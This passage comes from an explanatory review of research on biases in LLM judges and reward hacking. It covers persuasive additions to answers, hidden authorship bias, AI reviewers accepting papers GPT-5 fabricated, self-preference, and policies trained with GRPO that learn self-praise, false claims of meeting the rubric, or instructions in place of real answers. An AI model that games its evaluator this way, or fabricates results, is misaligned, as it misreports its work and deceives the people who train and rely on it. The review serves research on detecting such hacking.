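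The gain from expert approval falls from 2.49 to 1.5 percent when all cases are included, and most of that comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four judges. Its scores rose by an average of 4.6 percent, compared with 0.4 percent across the other three judges. On five of the six benchmarks, GPT-4o gave solutions lower scores when they had an expert's approval.

These changes are also small in absolute terms. The wrong solutions scored an average of 3.5 out of 5 before Hwang and colleagues added any persuasion, and the most effective technique, claiming that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, raised that by about 0.11 points. Some of the original score may be fair partial credit, because the solutions were coherently reasoned and a single slip could make them wrong. But a judge that accepted anything above the middle of the scale would have accepted most of them without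 any persuasion. For these judges, failing to penalise mathematical errors was a much larger problem than persuasion.

A small gain can still matter when a policy trains against the judge, as long as the gain is reliable. Consistency and reciprocity came closest to being reliable, since they raised scores in nearly every case, including most of those with GPT-4o. Combining techniques also raised scores by more than the sum of their separate gains. With the smaller Qwen judge, expert approval alone raised scores by an average of 1.4 percent and consistency alone by 2.4 percent, but together they raised them by 7.1 percent.

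The experiment had no neutral control, such as an added sentence that makes no appeal to the judge. Comparing the seven techniques partly makes up for this, because each adds a short piece of text to the same solutions. Some raised scores and others lowered them, so the content of the added text must matter, not just its presence. It is unknown how much of the 3.2 percent effect of the consistency technique a neutral sentence would also have produced.

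A smaller test illustrates the difficulty. The larger-scale results came from scores, but in this test the smaller Qwen judge compared solutions A and B to 100 questions and either chose one or declared a tie. With no added text, A won 36 percent of comparisons, B won 41 percent and 23 percent were ties. When A claimed expert approval, it won 41 percent, B won 40 percent and ties fell to 19 percent. Hwang and colleagues emphasise that the ranking reversed, but A's gain came mostly from former ties, since B lost only one percentage point. Ties also became rarer when A appealed to pity, but then B benefited. Added text seems to make this judge less likely to declare a tie, whichever solution it then favours.

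Hwang and colleagues also told the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion. This reduced the effect of some techniques, including consistency, but not the effect of identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before scoring tended to increase the effects.

### Labels that judges do not mention

*The Silent Judge* (2025) examines how judges respond to labels that identify who wrote an answer. The judges most favoured answers attributed to an expert, then those attributed to a human, a language model and an unknown author, in that order. They rarely mentioned the label when explaining their choice, and cited the answers' content instead.

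The order is sensible if the labels are true and the judge can't assess the answers fully. Experts answer medical questions better than most people, so a judge that can't work out the correct dose would be right to prefer the expert's reply. The preference is harder to defend when the text contains everything that matters, as with a short story, because knowing that an expert wrote it doesn't make it better.

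The effect also depends on the kind of label. In Ye and colleagues' tests, names of language models changed verdicts only 3.6 percentage points more often than simple repetition did, on average. Remarks about the author's personal identity changed them 8.5 points more often, though these remarks have no bearing on whether an answer is good. They hardly affected Claude 3.5, but ChatGPT changed nearly a third of its verdicts.

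This bias is difficult to find because judges don't mention the labels in their explanations. Developers often read these explanations to check whether a judge applied the right criteria. When a judge gives a citation as its reason, as in Ye and colleagues' case studies, a developer can notice this and change the instructions. When it prefers the answer labelled as an expert's and praises its clarity, the explanation looks sound. The only reliable test is to swap the labels without changing the answers and see whether the verdict follows the label.

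Knowing how an answer was produced can have a similar hidden effect on judges. Ye and colleagues had judges score revised answers with and without a record of the revision. Such a record resembles a claim to have checked one's work. Four of the six judges gave slightly higher scores when they saw the record, by up to 0.17 points, and two gave lower scores, by up to 0.29. On average, the record made no difference. Ye and colleagues note that the judges never named the revision as a factor.

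### Reviewers that raise concerns and still accept

A judge's explanation can also contain a serious objection that has no visible effect on the score. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write research papers on AI without doing any research. It invented data, graphed them and wrote complete papers with references and professional formatting.

The papers used five strategies, separately and all together. They reported unusually large improvements, compared the new method only with convenient alternatives, displayed elaborate statistics, polished the presentation, or included a proof with a hidden gap. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper and gave it an overall score. They saw only the paper and could not run experiments. GPT-5 knew nothing about the reviewers and received no feedback from them, so the papers did not result from training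 against them.

Jiang and colleagues turned scores into decisions by having the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, and then setting two thresholds. The first made the reviewers accept the same share of real papers as the conference did. The second was the score above which a real paper had at least a 50 percent chance of acceptance by the conference. Up to 82 percent of the invented papers passed, depending on the strategy.

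This figure measures how convincing the papers were as a whole. It can't be attributed to their references or statistics alone, because even a paper that used a single strategy had all the other features of an academic article. Accepting a fabricated paper also doesn't always mean that a reviewer reasoned badly. If fabrication is rare and a reviewer can't repeat the experiments, it can do little but assume that the reported results are real.

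More surprisingly, the reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Jiang and colleagues call this a conflict between concern and acceptance. Robinson and colleagues similarly found that models could recognise harmful advice but followed it anyway.

Another possible explanation is that the reviewers' concerns are weak evidence of fabrication. When Jiang and colleagues explicitly asked the reviewers to detect fabrication, the reviewers did barely better than chance. If the concerns in ordinary reviews are equally unreliable, reviewers raise them almost as often about honest papers as about invented ones. Suppose a reviewer raises a concern about 55 percent of invented papers and 50 percent of honest ones, and 5 percent of submissions are invented. A concern then increases the probability that a paper is invented only from 5 to 5.5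 percent, so a Bayesian reader would hardly change the score.

If this explanation is right, requiring the reviewers to reject every paper they doubted would not solve the problem. With these numbers, it would stop 55 percent of the invented papers but also reject half of the honest ones. The reviewers would first need a way to tell the two apart, such as access to the original data or the ability to run the code.

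## Preference for self-generated and machine-written text

GPT-5 wrote the invented papers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, and three other OpenAI models reviewed them. A reviewer related to the author might be easier to convince than an unrelated one, because it prefers the author's style or makes the same mistakes. The two are often closely related in AI training, and when a model grades its own drafts to improve them, it is both author and reviewer.

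### What a win rate leaves open

A judge may choose its own text over someone else's because its text is better. It may also favour its own text when that text is no better, or favour machine-written text whichever model wrote it. Suppose three judges each compare their own text with a person's in 100 pairs, and each chooses its own 70 times.

| Why the judge chooses its own text | Times it chooses its own text | Times its own text is better | Times it would choose equally good text by another model |
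|---|---|---|---|
| Its text is better | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| It favours its own text | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| It favours machine-written text | 70 | 50 | 70 |

A raw win rate gives only the first column, which is the same for all three. Researchers need correct answers or a trusted outside verdict to fill in the second column, and text of matching quality from another model to fill in the third.

### Recognition and familiarity

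The debate began with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries and chose the better one or, in a separate test, the one it had written. All three favoured their own summaries. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the average probabilities they gave to their own added up to more than 1. If both had applied the same standard of quality, the sum would have been 1, so quality alone can't explain the result.

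GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5 percent of the time. To test whether this ability, called self-recognition, causes self-preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90 percent, and self-preference rose with it along a straight line. Control copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, fell on the same line. Evaluators slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before training, so better writing did not justify the increase in self-preference.

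Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove causation. Another difficulty is that in both the training and the test, the model reads two summaries and names one, so a model that has learned to name its own summary may keep doing so when the question is about quality.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour familiar text, whether or not they recognise its author. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words),

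perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)].

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4, and if each probability is one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model because it consists of tokens the model was likely to choose.

The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The researchers could compute perplexity for six open models, four of which favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Self-preference would then be a special case of a preference for familiar text, which would also favour other models that write similarly. The researchers sorted existing answers by perplexity but did not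 alter it, so another property associated with low perplexity could explain the preference.

GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight models the paper measured, but perplexity could not be computed for it. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer to a rival's, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the rival's. The paper measures bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 0.52 for GPT-4.

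An accurate judge can also score high on this measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of these pairs. That would happen if GPT-4's answer was really better in 95 percent of pairs and people chose the worse answer by mistake 8 percent of the time. In that case, GPT-4's answer would really be better in 62 percent of the pairs where people preferred the rival's, so a judge that never made a mistake would have a "bias" of 0.62. Nobody knows the true error rates, but human votes are too noisy a standard when one side nearly always wins.

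### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, whose answers software can check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Pairs with exactly one correct answer are the most informative.

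Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. Much of their self-preference was legitimate, meaning they chose their own answer and it was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, the best-performing of these judges, chose its own answer on the mathematics problems, it was right 97 percent of the time.

Yet when the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time. The two figures are compatible because such cases were rare. For example, a judge's own answer might be the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 96 and in 86 percent of the other four, about 97 percent of its choices are right, even though it judges very poorly when its own answer is wrong.

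Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, and found that stronger models generally showed more of it. A strong model tends to fail only on hard problems, and whatever misled it while solving a problem can mislead it again while judging, so the pattern need not involve favouritism. Models showed harmful self-preference less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, especially if they had been trained to reason at length.

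### A control with another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. They replaced that answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from another model and kept the better competing answer the same. If the judge is just as likely to choose the replacement, authorship doesn't matter.

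The table shows some of the results as the average probability, in percent, that the judge gave to the worse answer. Subtraction gives the figures for another model's answer.

| Judge | Task | Questions | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Multiple choice | 50 | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
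| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 50 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reading comprehension | 2,341 | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 104 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In 44 percent of the experiments, judges showed no self-preference or were less likely to choose a worse answer when it was their own than when it was another model's. The last row is striking because it comes from news summaries, the kind of text Panickssery and colleagues used when they started the debate. But summaries have no answer key, so GPT-5 decided which one was worse.

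Self-preference remained statistically significant for seven of the eleven judges on the multiple-choice questions, and it shrank less on open-ended tasks than on mathematics. The results were similar, though less precise, when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's own. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the replacement contained a different mistake, which the judge would find easier to spot than its own.

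The other 89.6 percent is also harmful. On multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-72B had itself answered incorrectly, it gave another model's wrong answer a 43 percent chance of being better than the correct answer shown beside it. Random guessing would give 50 percent. On such questions, the judge is open to persuasion by almost any sender.

Measured self-preference in newer judges also depends on what a study controls for. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored its own text 1.09 points above others' text, GPT-5.5 0.86 points above and Claude Opus 4.7 0.51 points above, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below. These gaps reflect the quality of the text and the strictness of the judge as well as bias. According to the literature review in Żatuchin's *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), controlling for both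 quality and strictness removed the self-preference on three of four criteria. The review also mentions an experiment in which, of 20 judges given pairs of equal quality, eight favoured their own text and nine favoured the other.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds a more consistent effect in medicine. It compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer, so the quality of the answer can't explain a difference. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. This happened even when the answers were unlabelled, and naming who wrote them made the effect slightly smaller.

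The judges may have favoured their own answers without recognising them. Suppose that, by one model's standard, any advice on doses must mention a kidney function test. The model will mention the test in its own answer and mark down answers that leave it out. It will rank its own answer higher than other judges do because it writes and judges by the same standard. This would help explain why more of the effect survives on open-ended tasks, where standards differ more than in arithmetic.

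### A taste for machine-written text

In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two products, two scientific papers or two films based on short descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models were asked which item to buy or include, not which description was better written. A group of people did the same task with the pairs that included a description by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, without knowing who had written each description.

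| Items | Machine descriptions by | People choosing the machine version (%) | Models choosing the machine version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36 | 89 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 66 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61 | 78 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49 | 60 |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58 | 70 |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57 | 56 |

People preferred the human-written product descriptions, so better writing probably doesn't explain why the models chose GPT-4's versions 89 percent of the time. For abstracts, both people and models favoured GPT-4, so part of the models' preference may reflect quality. *AI AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, called the evidence on abstracts inconclusive.

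The human group had only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, so the human percentages are rough. The models' percentages may be too low, because some models often picked whichever description came first. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first option 80 percent of the time and decides by content otherwise. If it chooses the machine version in 90 percent of the cases it decides by content, its overall rate is only 58 percent.

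The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, and Żatuchin used this to look for self-preference. He treats the share of choices that go to the machine version as a sum of separate effects:

share = average + appeal of the writer + leaning of the chooser + γ (only if writer and chooser are the same model).

The writer's appeal accounts for how much all choosers favor a given model's text, and the chooser's leaning accounts for how much a given model favors machine text in general. γ is the additional preference a model has for its own text. Across all three kinds of item, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. There was a 97 percent chance of detecting an additional preference of 5 points, but the data can't rule out one below about 4 points.

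The shared effect is far larger, with all five models choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so whether models have the same preferences matters to his business. His analysis uses public data, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing when they screen résumés. Models rewrote the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were widely used. Each model then chose between the original summary and its own version. After statistical controls for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models favoured their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's 82-point gap means that, in 100 pairs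 of equal quality, it would choose its own version 91 times and the human one nine times. In a simulated selection for interviews, candidates with a summary written by the evaluating model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but no model chose between a human summary and one by a different model, so the experiment cannot show whether the models favoured their own text or machine text in general. Their comparisons between two machine-written versions suggest a general preference for machine text. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own version over two rivals' by 12 and 15.5 points, Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's version to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human judgements set the standard of quality, but that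 standard was imprecise because only three people judged each combination of models.

### Shared errors between sender and evaluator

An evaluator's preference for machine-written text matters most when it compares human-written answers with model-written ones. In training, the policy writes all the answers, so this preference favours one over another only if some are more typical of machine writing. Errors that the policy and the evaluator share are a greater danger in training, because they make the evaluator less likely to notice that an answer is wrong.

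Suppose the evaluator in the dosage case can judge whether the argument for a dose seems sound, and its blind spots are unrelated to the sender's. If it is as reliable as the specialist who approved 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, its judgment that an argument seems sound is as strong a piece of evidence as the specialist's approval, 6.5 dB.

Now suppose the sender and evaluator have learned the same mistaken rule about kidney function. The sender's wrong answers come from this rule, and the evaluator uses the same rule to check them, so it finds 60 percent of them sound. The weight of evidence from a sound-seeming argument drops to 1.8 dB, and the posterior probability that the answer is correct is only 0.39. A Bayesian evaluator that knew about the shared rule would reject the answer despite finding no flaw in the argument. An evaluator that trusts its own check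 accepts three times as many wrong answers as before.

For this to happen, the sender only has to write down the reasoning that led it to the wrong dose. It doesn't have to study the evaluator or gain anything from misleading it. Invented citations and false claims of expert approval, by contrast, help a policy only if the evaluator rewards them.

When the sender and evaluator were the same model, Chen and colleagues found that judges often chose their own wrong answers over an available correct one. In Roytburg and colleagues' control, judges also gave considerable weight to other models' wrong answers on questions that the judges themselves had failed, which extends the finding to other senders.

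Judges also appear to favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined judges that never scored their own output, and Żatuchin's review puts the advantage for same-family models at 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In another experiment in the review, which used clinical questions and doctors' judgements as the standard, the advantage was 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 points among Gemma models. Shared errors, a shared style or both could explain these figures.

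One older result suggests that agreement matters more than authorship. Żatuchin applied his test to data that Tan and colleagues published in 2024, in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The premium for a model's own text was 15 points, though the estimate is very uncertain with only four models. A passage that a model writes to answer a question contains the answer that model would already give. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, both descriptions drew on the same facts, and the premium was close to zero.

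The rest is inference, because none of these experiments measured how often two different models make the same mistake and then tested whether one accepts the other's argument for it. Most of them also showed the judge two texts at once, whereas the evaluator in the dosage case sees only one reply. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, and so is how much a judge from another model family would reduce it. Researchers could measure the effect by having several models argue for their own wrong answers and comparing how often related and unrelated evaluators accept arguments that experts consider equally convincing.

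## What a model learns when it is trained against an evaluator

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what to add to an answer and measured the effect on an evaluator. Reinforcement learning can find effective additions without anyone choosing them, because the policy's answers vary by chance and training makes whatever scores well more common, whether that is a correct dose or a phrase the evaluator happens to favour.

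### From a small advantage to a habit

In each step of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the policy generates several answers to a question and the evaluator scores them. The update then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the dosage question. All eight deserve a score of 0.4, but two contain the words "I have checked the guideline", for which the evaluator adds 0.1. The average score is then 0.425, which puts these two answers 0.075 above average and the other six 0.025 below. The update makes the two answers more likely, along with the claim they contain. More of the next answers will contain the claim, and the next update will reinforce it again. The policy does not need to intend to persuade anyone, and it receives only scores from the evaluator.

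The habit forms slowly at first, because the policy learns about a phrase from a group of answers only if some of them contain it and others don't. If 1 percent of answers contain the phrase, only 8 percent of groups of eight include it. At 10 percent, 57 percent of groups do. In the simplest model of such training, the log-odds of using the phrase rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that contain it. Going from 1 to 10 percent then takes about three and a half times as long as going from 10 to 90 percent. The model therefore predicts a long period of little change followed by a rapid rise, even if the evaluator never changes.

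Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise averages out over many updates because it favours no particular kind of answer, but bias does not, because it depends on features that the policy can produce at will. The researchers define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays level or falls. This excludes the milder case in which quality rises, but less than it would have with an unbiased judge. In ordinary training, developers see only the combined score, so they can't tell whether quality or bias is rising.

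### A judge with a known bias

To separate the two parts, the researchers built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a bias to the judge themselves. One copy of the language model Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another copy checks only whether the answer has a certain feature. The policy trains on

rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not).

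The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model trained with GRPO. It practised on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions, or on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The bonus went to one of four features:

- **Lexical:** particular words or phrases, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Tone:** kind wishes and polite or reassuring closing remarks.
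- **Self-praise:** statements that the answer is good or does what the user asked.
- **Format:** a fixed structure, such as exactly three sections.

Combining the two task sets with the four features gave eight settings, and reward hacking appeared in six of them. The onset in the table is the first step at which the average bonus passes one threshold and the share of answers with the feature, among those with top training scores, reaches another. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The bonus threshold ranged from 0.08 to 0.12, equivalent to 16 to 24 percent of answers receiving the bonus, and the feature threshold ranged from 15 to 30 percent. Neither condition uses the rubric score, so the onset marks when the feature became common, and quality may have begun to fall at a different step.

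| Task set | Feature | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
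| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. An answer was successful if its rubric score exceeded 0.5. For example, if 20 percent of unsuccessful answers contained self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 12 percent of successful ones did.

Within each task set, the lower a feature's odds ratio, the longer the policy took to discover it. The proposed explanation is that a feature that often accompanies good answers becomes more common as those answers do, while a feature that accompanies bad answers has to overcome their low rubric scores. If odds ratio and onset were unrelated, both task sets would show this order by chance 1 time in 36.

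Further runs with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, for format on VerInstruct and for the lexical feature on HealthBench, weaken this explanation. The researchers state that the relationship holds for every bonus size, but their figures support this only within a single setting. They computed odds ratios over the first 30 and the first 60 steps. At the same bonus and over the same period, format had a higher odds ratio than the lexical feature in five of six comparisons, yet the policy always discovered format much later. The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature is at the start, which has a large effect in the simple model above.

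The researchers attribute the lack of hacking in the two settings to the rarity of the rewarded features. The bonus was available throughout and was worth half of the rubric's scale, but the training score and the rubric score stayed close together. Few answers to a VerInstruct task end with kind wishes, and few answers to a medical question follow a rigid structure, so the policy may hardly ever have received the bonus. The researchers expect that longer training would have led to hacking, but they did not test this. A serious bias can evidently go unnoticed in one training run and could still lead to hacking in a longer run, or in one that starts from a model that already uses the feature.

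Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps in every run except the one for format on VerInstruct. Qwen3-4B seems to have difficulty producing that format. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the format in 66 percent of attempts and the other features in 95 to 100 percent. The policy took more than 450 steps to adopt self-praise, even though the untrained model could easily produce it on request.

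### What the bonus did to the answers

The researchers then tested the trained models without any bonus. They used IFBench, another test of instruction following, for models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench's own test for models trained on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench score | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| With lexical bonus | 27.3 | 44.4 |
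| With format bonus | 27.3 | – |
| With tone bonus | – | 43.2 |
| With self-praise bonus | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving both models about 10 points below those trained on the rubric score alone and well below the model they started from. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone bonuses led to the milder case that the formal definition leaves out, in which models improve but by less than they would have without the bonus. With the tone bonus, they made less than a tenth of the improvement they would otherwise have made.

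Testing only on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, could have hidden this damage. The VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the one trained on the rubric score alone. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also rewarded the habits the model had learned from the bonus.

Reading individual answers also did not reliably reveal the hacking. A monitoring model that examined a few answers at a time, together with the policy's reasoning, flagged none of the three HealthBench runs with hacking. An agent that could compare answers from early and late in training found all six cases. A friendly closing remark looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when a reader notices that nearly every answer now has one.

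### What an injected bias can show about natural ones

Because the researchers added the bias themselves, they could train the same policy on the same tasks with and without it. The comparison gives good evidence that the bonus caused the habits and the lower scores. The researchers gave the policy no description of the bonus, so the experiment also confirms that a policy can find a bias from scores alone.

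The onset steps are a poor guide to how soon a policy would find a natural bias, because CHERRL's bonus was very large. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments with wrong mathematical solutions, the most effective persuasive technique raised scores by about 0.11 points out of 5, or 2 percent of the scale. CHERRL's bonus was more than 20 times as large, and even the smallest one tested was 30 percent of the scale. For the lexical feature on HealthBench, reducing the bonus from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed the onset from step 70 to step 133.

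The rubric score was also only a proxy for true quality. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their marks differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095. That is fairly close, but the average does not show whether the judge was equally accurate before and after hacking began. If the judge had biases of its own, the policy could exploit those too, and CHERRL would count the result as an improvement in quality.

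Finally, the bonus is added to the rubric score, so a policy earns the most reward by both praising itself and writing a good answer. A natural bias can be worse, because if a judge accepts a claim that the answer contains a derivation, the policy can get credit for the derivation without writing it.

### Claims of having met the rubric

A policy learned to do this without any injected bias in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the small model learns to imitate complete answers by a larger teacher model, which sees the rubric and is instructed to maximise the score without mentioning the rubric. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers, and the teacher shows it at each point which next words would be likely if it knew the rubric.

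Both models were then trained against the same judge, Qwen3-32B, which decided whether the answer met each rubric criterion, without giving an explanation. The questions came from RubricHub Science, a collection of scientific and technical problems.

One question asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the model that had started with imitation described a derivation instead of carrying it out. It stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and factual, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks and gave 0.648 to the other model's response, which wrote out formulas.

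The researchers searched for such claims with a list of key words and phrases, which flagged 3,082 of the first model's 4,096 answers. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. The table gives the average score of all 4,096 answers, including the unflagged ones, which kept their original scores.

| Stage of grading | Average score |
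|---|---|
| Original | 0.8297 |
| After regrading | 0.4224 |
| After a further check of the quoted evidence | 0.4040 |

These figures apply only to the model prepared by imitation, at step 600 and on RubricHub Science. The average score of the model prepared by distillation fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, mostly because the search flagged just 1.7 percent of its answers. That fall implies that the flagged answers lost about 0.3 points each, compared with 0.57 for those of the first model. The evidence for the second model's honesty is therefore mainly that it rarely made such claims, and much less that its average changed little after regrading.

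The 0.42 figure also does not describe every model trained by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. In the paper's main comparison, a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded every answer with similar instructions to disregard unsupported claims. Two models trained this way, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored 0.682 and 0.815 on RubricHub Science. Models given the better preparation still scored higher, at 0.735 and 0.829, but by a much smaller margin.

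This kind of hacking can also stop further learning. For 41.2 percent of the questions, all eight of the first model's answers received full marks. Since GRPO compares answers within a group, these equal rubric scores can't train the policy to favor one answer over another, even if one contains a real derivation.

The researchers suspect that the habit came from the teacher, whose answers may have mixed claims of compliance with real content. The student would have copied both, and reinforcement learning would have kept the part that was easier to produce. This fits CHERRL's finding that a policy must produce a feature before training can spread it.

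Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not solve the problem. In a separate run without it, the model learned to write instructions for an answer instead of answering. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote that one should provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance, but did neither. The judge gave this response 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a rule for detecting such instructions flagged 42.6 percent of answers, and regrading reduced the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

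### The gap between proxy and gold scores

Developers who don't know what a policy has learned can't search for it with key words. They can instead compare the training score, or proxy, with the score that a more trusted evaluator gives the same answers, called the gold score. In terms of the sum above,

proxy − gold = bias of the training judge − bias of the trusted judge + noise.

True quality cancels out of the gap between the two judges' scores. A constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter, but a gap that grows during training suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. Any bias the judges share also cancels out, so the gap can't reveal it.

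Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the gold score. On answers Qwen gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

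With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. To see what the policy was learning, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit. The table gives the point-weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

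| Training judge | Medical questions (%) | Scientific questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | from 39 to 65 | from 63 to 75 |
| Strong | 15–21, no upward trend | 19–28, no upward trend |

The rise in credits that the panel rejected matters more than their level. Even if the policy had learned nothing, its answers would vary between checkpoints, and some would happen to trigger the judge's mistakes. Some of the rejected credits may also have been correct, because the panel is not clearly more accurate than the strong judge. On other answers, the two matched human experts' verdicts about equally well, and the weak judge matched them less well.

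On HealthBench, a separate check on the medical runs, the policy trained against the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained against the strong judge reached a higher score and roughly kept it. By this measure, training against the weak judge was still better than no training, but it went on too long, and the training score did not show when to stop. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits on medical questions again rose by about 25 percentage points.

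The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. A criterion in the dosage case might require the reply to name a guideline and state its recommended dose.

- In 36 percent of cases, the judge accepted part of what the criterion required, such as the name of the guideline without the dose.
- In 35 percent, it credited something the answer only implied, as if a reply that recommends a lower dose must be following some guideline.
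- In 29 percent, it accepted something related but different, such as general remarks about doses in kidney disease.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A policy can earn points from any of them with text that only comes close to what the rubric asks for, without flattery or a false credential.

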